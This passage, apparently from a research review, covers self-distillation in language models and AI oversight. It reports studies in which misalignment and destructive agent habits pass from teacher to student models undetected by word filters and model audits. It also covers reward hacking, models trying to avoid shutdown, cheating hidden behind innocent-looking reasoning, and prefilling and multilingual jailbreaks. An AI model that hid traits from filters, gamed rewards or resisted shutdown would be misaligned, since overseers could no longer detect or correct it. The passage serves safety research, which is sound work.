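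In language models the effect is less dependable. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, using LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized matrices and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. Before training, one Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, and in 12.9% with no system prompt. These tests mostly concern animal preferences in small open models. Cloud and colleagues found more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

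### Misalignment from a teacher that only scores

Models can pass on harmful traits as well as harmless ones such as animal preferences. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a student can inherit such misalignment through harmless prompts.

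They made each teacher by fine-tuning an ordinary model on bad answers for one subject and one type of task, such as medical advice. They trained each student from the same ordinary model in one of three ways. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B students gave coherent but misaligned answers, averaged over four teachers. The rate was 6.7% for the ordinary model and 83.3% for the teachers.

| Training method | Who writes the answers | What the teacher supplies | Varied everyday prompts | Mathematics problems |
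|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Teacher | The text alone | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Off-policy distillation | Teacher | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The probability of each token the student wrote | 67.2% | 24.5% |

With on-policy distillation, the student trained only on text it generated, and the teacher supplied one number per token. On everyday prompts, the student still became more misaligned than with ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because the teacher's guidance applied to text the student was likely to generate anyway. SDPO, OPSD and SDFT normally compare many possible tokens at each position, so they give the student more information about its teacher than this method.

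The researchers removed misaligned answers before each update, to rule out the teacher reinforcing an occasional bad answer from the student. This left 80% to 85% of the student's text. After three passes through the data, the student was as misaligned as one trained without the filter. The misalignment must therefore come largely from how the teacher scores acceptable text.

A teacher can pass misalignment to a student even when the training text consists of correct solutions. Training a student on a misaligned teacher's probabilities for the solutions included in a mathematics dataset raised the student's misalignment rate from 6.7% to 21.8%.

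To separate the teacher's influence from that of the text, the researchers kept the prompts the same but had one misaligned model write the answers and another supply the probabilities. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B students gave misaligned answers to four kinds of test prompt.

| Teacher misaligned on | Writer misaligned on | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Financial tutoring |
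|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

The student's pattern of misalignment followed the teacher and hardly depended on the writer. In this table, the teacher also largely determined how much misalignment the student inherited. Changing the teacher moved the average by 35 to 40 points, compared with one to four for changing the writer. Askin and colleagues conclude instead that the data determine the amount, while the teacher determines where misalignment spreads. The data mattered mainly through the choice of prompts, since mathematics problems transmitted far less misalignment than everyday questions did.

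An aligned teacher had the opposite effect. When the original model taught misaligned students, all three training methods reduced misalignment to nearly the original model's level. An aligned teacher could repair a student even with the same bad answers that had misaligned it. The repair was more complete than the damage had been, possibly because the models had received extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them.

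These teachers were separate copies that the researchers had misaligned on purpose. A self-teacher with the student's own weights has no such hidden difference to pass on. It can make the student less safe only if its context brings out bad behaviour, or if it is updated along with the student many times, as in progressive misalignment. The same evidence suggests that a self-teacher frozen at an aligned starting point should tend to keep the student close to that point. Askin and colleagues used LoRA, so their results don't show whether misalignment would transfer as strongly when training changes all the weights.

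### Dispositions that pass between model families

The gradient argument gives no reason to expect transfer between models with different starting weights, but Tang and Yen (2026) found some in *Imprinting*. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept harm and another to avoid it, using 22 short scenarios that end in a choice between the two. Both versions then answered ordinary reasoning and knowledge questions, and the researchers trained students from other models on only the correct answers.

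They tested the students with scenarios that set a business goal against a risk of harming people. Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, avoided harm in 51.5% of cases after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 28.1% after learning from the harm-accepting one. When the student wrote the answers and the teachers only scored them, the gap shrank from 23 points to nine. So on-policy training transmitted less of the trait than fine-tuning here, unlike in Askin and colleagues' experiments. The student and teachers divide text into different tokens, so the researchers had to estimate the teachers' scores, and this may have weakened the signal.

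Much of the effect came from the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen different words. These were often ordinary words, such as "how" and "rather". Leaving these tokens out of the loss cut Granite's gap to 9.5 points, while leaving out the same number of random tokens did not reduce it. The gap persisted when other models rephrased all the answers. Training on safety preferences afterwards made students avoid harm more often, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less often than students of the original Qwen3-32B.

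Teachers based on a Mistral model had weaker effects, and they had no effect on Granite. The students' willingness to answer openly harmful requests was not consistently linked to the teacher.

### Self-distillation as safety training

An aligned teacher can make a student safer, so developers can also use self-distillation for safety training if some context makes the model behave well. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* does this with a method called OPSA. The *safety tax* is the loss of reasoning ability that often follows safety training.

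In OPSA, the student answers a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. A frozen self-teacher scores each answer after being given an extra instruction, which encourages refusal if the request is harmful and helpfulness if it isn't. Because no reference solution exists for safety, the researchers wrote 30 instructions and measured each one's *teacher flip rate*, the share of harmful requests for which it turned the model's unsafe answer into a safe one. In all three models tested, instructions with higher flip rates produced safer students. The researchers tried only three instructions per model, but the probability of getting the expected order in all three models by chance is one in 216.

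The table compares OPSA with ThinkSafe, which fine-tunes a model on safe answers that the model itself wrote when its prompt included an instruction to refuse. The figures for harmful answers are averages over three tests, and those for reasoning are averages over five tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Harmful answers: before | ThinkSafe | OPSA | Reasoning: before | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
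|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% | 19.0% | 15.4% | 51.7 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% | 13.8% | 3.9% | 71.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 84.0 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% | 42.0% | 32.3% | 61.2 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% | 10.0% | 8.8% | 73.0 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

OPSA made every model much safer with little loss in average reasoning performance. Some individual scores fell more, however, and Qwen3-0.6B dropped from 75.7% to 64.1% on the mathematics benchmark MATH500. Models also became more cautious with harmless requests. In one test, the share that Qwen3-1.7B refused rose from 0% to 21%.

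The instruction changed the teacher's predictions most in the first ten tokens of an answer, so OPSA worked best against *prefilling*, an attack that forces the answer to begin with compliant words. Prefilling attacks succeeded 13% of the time on the original Qwen3-8B and never after OPSA. An attacker program that kept revising its request still succeeded 12.8% of the time after OPSA, compared with 29.8% before training and 8.6% after ThinkSafe.

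Two later papers identify problems with the teacher's signal. According to *EOPSA* (2026), a safety instruction loses its influence once the student is well into a harmful answer, so the teacher then gives little useful guidance. The instruction also changes the teacher's style, which dilutes the safety part of the signal. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) describes how a self-teacher given written safety principles starts to favour short, cautious answers with little variety.

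### Other languages and private information

Many models refuse a harmful request in English but comply when it comes in a language with less training data. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the student only the translated request, while the self-teacher also saw the English original and an instruction to reason in English before answering in the other language. With on-policy training, the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 21.2% to 2.0% across ten languages. In Swahili, which was not among the four training languages, it fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test stayed at 48%.

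The self-teacher's context had a large effect. When it contained a model refusal instead of the English request and instruction, attacks succeeded 11.6% of the time and the knowledge score fell sharply to 18.6%. A student can imitate a refusal without learning to tell which requests are harmful.

A personal assistant has to decide which information to share, not just whether to refuse a request. To book a medical appointment, for example, it may need to mention the user's symptoms but not their salary. SELFCI, a method from *It Takes Two* (2026), trains a model to make this distinction using two self-teachers. The model first uses labels in the training data to explain why each piece of information should or should not be shared. One self-teacher receives the reasons to share, the other receives the reasons to withhold, and the student minimises the average of its reverse KL divergences from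 both. This moves the student towards the geometric mean of their predictions, so a word that would reveal the salary becomes unlikely if either self-teacher gives it a very low probability.

With SELFCI, the share of tasks in which Qwen3-4B revealed everything it needed to and nothing else rose from 26.0% to 57.3%. With GRPO, it reached 26.9%. In a separate test with tool-using agents, the rate at which the model leaked private information fell from 41% to 32%.

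The two methods differ in whether they update the teacher. In Qin and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-8B, training with a frozen teacher lowered the attack success rate from 21.7% to 10.0%. Training with a teacher that moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step raised it to 35.5%, leaving the model less safe than before training. With SELFCI, by contrast, freezing the teacher cut the share of fully successful tasks for Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 55.3% to 47.1%. The results probably differ because Qin and colleagues' teacher already refused reliably in English, so updates could only weaken the behaviour the student was meant to copy, whereas SELFCI's teacher was still learning its task.

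### What reading the training data can reveal

The outcome of these experiments depended on the context, the teacher's existing dispositions and the number of rounds over which its weights followed the student's. Of these, only the context appears in the training data, where a developer can read it, whether it is OPSA's safety instruction or a user's complaint, and remove anything plainly harmful. But a context's wording is a poor predictor of its effect, as the results with "Excellent" and with correct refusals show. Measuring how the context changes the teacher's answers, as with the flip rate, is more informative but still misses changes that build up over later rounds.

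The training settings include the number of rounds and the rule for updating the teacher, but only testing the student can show how these affect safety.

A teacher's dispositions are the hardest thing to detect by reading its outputs. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, gave a teacher agent a habit of deleting files and accounts, then had it write plans for safe tasks, such as listing directories. They discarded every plan that matched any of 25 patterns for words like "delete" and trained a student on the rest. On new tasks that allowed deletion but didn't require it, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The student's rate varied from 9% to 60% between training runs. Having a language model audit the examples did not prevent the transfer either.

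The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teachers' plans but less than 1% of the control teachers'. Counting the rejected plans would therefore give a clue to the bias that someone reading only the remaining plans would miss.

A small trial run can also make training look safer than it is. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, trained students on different amounts of unrelated text from teachers with a hidden trait. With 1,000 examples, the teacher's favourite animal stood out from the alternatives in two cases out of 16, and a student whose teacher preferred tigers might prefer lions. With 40,000 examples, the right animal stood out in 14 cases. When the teacher had a malicious system prompt, students gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of test prompts after 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000,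 compared with 2.0% for a control. Repeating a small set of examples had less effect than adding new ones, so a developer can't reproduce the full risk by training for longer on a sample.

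## Arguments about oversight when a model supplies its own training signal

The safety experiments so far tested a few open models with a few kinds of context. Nobody has tested whether people could oversee a much more capable system that learns mostly from its own predictions, so both sides of the debate rely on arguments. The debate began well before the methods of January 2026.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

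Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described a scheme now known as iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). Suppose a person has a model that can handle small office tasks, and a client wants a full-time assistant. The person gives one copy of the model the calendar and another the budget, then combines their work. This step, *amplification*, gives better results than one copy could alone. In the *distillation* step, a new model learns to produce the combined result directly. Copies of the new model then help the person in the next round:

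A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

Here H is the person and A[n] is the model after n rounds.

Privileged context in self-distillation resembles this help, because in both cases a model does better with something extra and training teaches it to do without. The two methods differ in where the goal comes from. IDA has no outside measure of a good answer, so, as Christiano and colleagues explain, the goal exists only in how the person splits up a question and combines the parts. The person didn't have to handle every question in their experiments, because a second model learned to predict the person's decisions and produced the training data. The researchers kept updating that model as A changed.

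The safety case for IDA works by induction. If the first model does what the person wants, and amplification and distillation always preserve this, then the model after any number of rounds does what the person wants. Each round has to be very reliable, because with an independent 1% chance of failure per round, the chance of completing 100 rounds without a failure is 37%.

Self-distillation can start from a model with safety training, but it doesn't meet the other conditions in the argument for IDA. The model gets its help from a piece of text, and no person has to approve the predictions it makes with that text. Progressive misalignment shows that repeated distillation can make a model less safe even when the text is harmless. That result doesn't refute IDA, because no person took part in those runs.

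The case for IDA remains largely untested. Christiano and colleagues tried it on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of H. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the true answers, but the experiments give no evidence on whether people can split up real problems in this way. Critics also object to the induction. A model may behave well only because it lacks the power to do harm, in which case its behaviour is a poor guide to how a more capable successor will behave.

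*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* is a critical post, but it acknowledges that a human takes part in every round. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person also inspects the model, with the model's help, whenever the training target changes. Self-distillation includes neither the human participation nor the inspection unless a developer adds them.

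### Errors that teacher and student share

One argument against relying on a self-teacher runs as follows:

1. The student and the self-teacher have the same weights, or nearly the same.
2. A mistaken belief stored in those weights will therefore usually affect both.
3. Training changes the student only where the two disagree.
4. Training therefore tends to leave their shared mistakes alone.

If the model also chooses its own training data, a mistake can grow from one generation to the next. *Research agenda supervising AIs improving AIs* gives the example of a model that removes "factually implausible" texts from its successor's training data. If the model were slightly biased against a group of people, it would judge favourable texts about them to be less plausible and remove more of those texts. The successor would then learn from data that is less favourable to the group, and might filter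 the next model's data more harshly.

One reply is that training still uses tests and human feedback. A program that divides by zero crashes regardless of what the model predicts, and the error message can make the self-teacher's predictions differ from the student's. The second premise is therefore false wherever such feedback exists. But this doesn't help with mistakes that the feedback doesn't reveal, such as a security hole in a program that passes all its tests.

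Outside feedback also changes the weights only through the predictions the model makes when given that feedback. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (ICML 2026) studied self-teachers given a correct rollout sampled from the model. The student's first attempts became more accurate, but its answers became less varied, and drawing more samples stopped helping. The paper attributes this to the feedback passing through the model's existing biases. A test can therefore identify a good answer without determining what the student learns from it.

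### Models that judge their own work

Shared mistakes matter most when the model also decides which answers are right. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are right and, acting as judge, the model accepts all of those and six of the wrong ones. A student that learns to give only the accepted kinds of answer will be right 87% of the time, up from 40%. If the judge's errors are random, a second round of the same filtering raises accuracy to 98.5%. If they come from a fixed misconception, later rounds can't remove them, and the judge will approve every answer even though 13% are wrong.

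Recent studies, several of which Yang and colleagues review, suggest that such misconceptions are common. Tsui (2025) found that models can correct an error in a user's message but miss the same error in their own earlier output. This could affect SDPO, which presents the student's rollout to the self-teacher as the model's own reply. Li and colleagues (2026) found that model judges favour answers from related models, so using a different member of the same family as the judge may not be enough to avoid bias. Another 2026 study examined agents that keep or discard skills according to a judge's verdicts. It showed that collecting more verdicts no longer helps when the rate of false approvals is above a certain level.

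Training a model towards a judge's approval makes *reward hacking* possible. Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models to exploit harmless scoring rules, such as a flawed measure of poetry. The models then behaved badly in unrelated ways, including attempts to avoid being shut down. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a model can keep cheating while its written reasoning looks innocent, so reading the reasoning isn't a reliable check.

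Pure self-distillation is less exposed to one form of this problem, in which a student could lower its loss by steering towards text on which the self-teacher will agree with it. The usual gradient ignores how early tokens affect later ones, so it doesn't reward such steering. This protection disappears when a developer adds a reward from a model judge. It also doesn't help when a judge's mistaken critique goes straight into the self-teacher's prompt.

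In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers and rank training signals by strength, from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided assessment of itself. They observe that stronger signals go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement.

### Whether people can audit the signal

A developer who uses GRPO with a program that compares final answers can read the program and know what training rewards. Self-distillation has no such rule, because its training signal comes from the model's weights, which nobody can read. SDPO computes 21 advantages at each position, so an answer of 764 tokens receives 16,044 values, while GRPO gives the whole answer one value. If oversight requires knowing what a system will learn to prefer before it learns it, self-distillation seems to make oversight harder.

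This comparison favors written rewards too much. Many rewards come from a trained model that is no easier to read than a self-teacher, and even when the reward is a simple rule, people often fail to foresee how a model will exploit it. Self-distillation also leaves more evidence, because a developer can read the privileged context and display the advantage of each token, as Hübotter and colleagues did for the answer containing `range`.

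If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen values and finds nothing wrong, up to 1% of all values could still be bad, at 95% confidence, or 160 values in the answer above. The auditor also may not be able to tell whether a single value is good or bad. Making "Sure" slightly more likely as the first word of an answer is harmful when someone asks how to build a bomb, but the training text may contain only requests for recipes, where the same change is harmless.

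Nobody can establish what self-distillation teaches a model by reading its training signal, but much the same is true of any learned reward. In both cases, developers have to test the trained model.

### Whether evaluation can keep pace

Self-distillation takes little compute. OPSD, for example, used one short rollout per problem where GRPO used eight long ones. A program can run the loop without people, and each improved student can become the next teacher. Safety evaluation, however, takes expert time, and Yang and colleagues describe this mismatch between automatic improvement and slow, costly human evaluation as a structural limit. If the gains also compound, a model could become dangerous before anyone has finished testing an earlier version.

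The evidence for compounding gains is weak. Nearly all the gains came from one round when there were no outside answers, and most came within three or four rounds when there was outside feedback. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude in their survey that open-ended self-improvement is still limited by the need for outside evidence, the risk of collapse and the computation required. On present evidence, self-distillation alone is unlikely to cause runaway growth in ability.

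A weaker version of the argument still holds, because an evaluation can go out of date even if the model's abilities don't grow. Suppose a company trains its assistant on users' replies every week, and a full safety evaluation takes two weeks. By the time each evaluation ends, the company has updated the model twice more. In the experiments on progressive misalignment, safety changed a lot while mathematics and instruction-following changed little, so stable ability scores wouldn't justify skipping the next evaluation. The company could run automated tests every week, but if models related to the assistant write or grade them, those models may share its blind spots.

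### AI agents that conduct AI research

Fears of runaway progress are usually about AI agents doing the work of AI researchers, which is a different process from self-distillation. In self-distillation, people choose the method and the model's predictions supply the training target. A research agent can change the method by writing training code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. The model it improves doesn't have to be a copy of the agent.

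In *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 each took one alignment failure, searched the literature, proposed a remedy and trained another model with it. An objective benchmark then measured whether the remedy worked. The paper contrasts this with tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement could let an agent's errors pass.

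The two routes can overlap, since an agent might choose self-distillation as its training method. But we can't infer much about one from evidence about the other. If self-distillation stalls after three rounds, a research agent can switch to another method, so the weak evidence for sustained gains from self-distillation doesn't justify confidence that automated research will stall too.

### What laboratory safety frameworks measure

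AI labs have mostly written their rules on self-improvement with automated research in mind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. One sign of the Critical level for self-improvement is that new generations of models arrive five times as fast as before for several months.

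*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post from May 2026, argues that this sign comes too late. At five times the normal speed, seven months would contain almost three years of progress. The post adds that Anthropic used a threshold of twice the normal speed, and that OpenAI doesn't define a generation precisely enough to measure the speed. In the documentation for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators. The post proposes a halt once an independent body finds that models succeed half the time at tasks that take people two months.

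Self-distillation counts towards these thresholds only if it speeds up AI progress. A model that loses its refusals over 15 rounds while its abilities stay the same wouldn't cross any of them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but no separate tier for self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) presented it as an account of how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules, and said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation.

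General alignment tests are more likely to catch such a loss. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes keeping models in isolated environments during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them when staff use them, and adding further protections for public release. These checks follow the stages of a model's use, but a self-distillation run could go through hundreds of updates within one stage. A test at the end would show that safety had fallen, but not when or why.

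OpenAI has also begun to let in outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI is also changing its *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. Measurement remains the weak point, as Chen and colleagues found fewer papers on measuring self-improvement well enough for governance than on any other part of the field they surveyed.

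### Proposed safeguards

Researchers have tested frozen teachers more than any other safeguard. Freezing the teacher prevented the rise in harmful compliance in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' off-policy runs, and it can also protect accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that when the teacher of R1-Distill-7B moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step, answers shortened faster and accuracy fell further than with a frozen teacher. They suggest that a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher, which then trains an even more confident student.

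Refreshing the teacher occasionally may work slightly better than freezing it permanently. When Wang and colleagues copied the student fully into the teacher every ten steps, the model averaged 72.9% on five benchmarks after training on mathematics, compared with 71.9% when the teacher never changed. Developers could also run a safety test before each refresh and keep the old teacher if the student fails. Combining refreshes with safety tests in this way appears to be untested.

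Other proposals test the model between rounds. *ReSI* (2026) notes that safety training for one version of a model doesn't necessarily carry over to the next. In each round, automated research produces several candidate versions. A candidate qualifies only if it is safer than its predecessor, still follows instructions and doesn't refuse too many harmless requests. The next round starts from the qualifying candidate with the largest measured gain in safety. This rule also favours candidates that scored well by luck, so a developer would need to confirm the gain on new questions. *SAHOO* (2026) sets its alarm thresholds by measuring how much a model normally drifts, and adds a loss term that penalises breaking safety constraints. Nobody appears to have tried either method on the training that produced progressive misalignment.

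Data filters have had one direct test, in which training on the harmless prompts that Abdel Sadek and colleagues ranked safest helped Qwen3 slightly but made Phi-4 less safe. Their ranking relies on a measure of how strongly a model prefers unsafe answers:

J(θ) = average of [ log π_θ(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺| − log π_θ(y⁻ | x) / |y⁻| ]

The average runs over a set of harmful requests x. For each request, y⁺ is an unsafe answer from an already misaligned model, y⁻ is the original model's safe answer, and |y| is an answer's length. A prompt's score is ∇J · (θ′ − θ), where θ and θ′ are the model's weights before and after one update on that prompt. A positive score predicts that the update will make unsafe answers more likely relative to safe ones. To filter prompts by this score, a developer must know in advance which failure to look for and have a model that already shows it.

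An outside check in every round comes closest to what IDA requires but has the least evidence supporting it. Zhou and colleagues stopped updating their agents' teacher when a benchmark score fell, but a similar rule for safety would need test questions that neither the model nor related models wrote or graded. Each round would also need enough of these questions to detect a change of a few percentage points.
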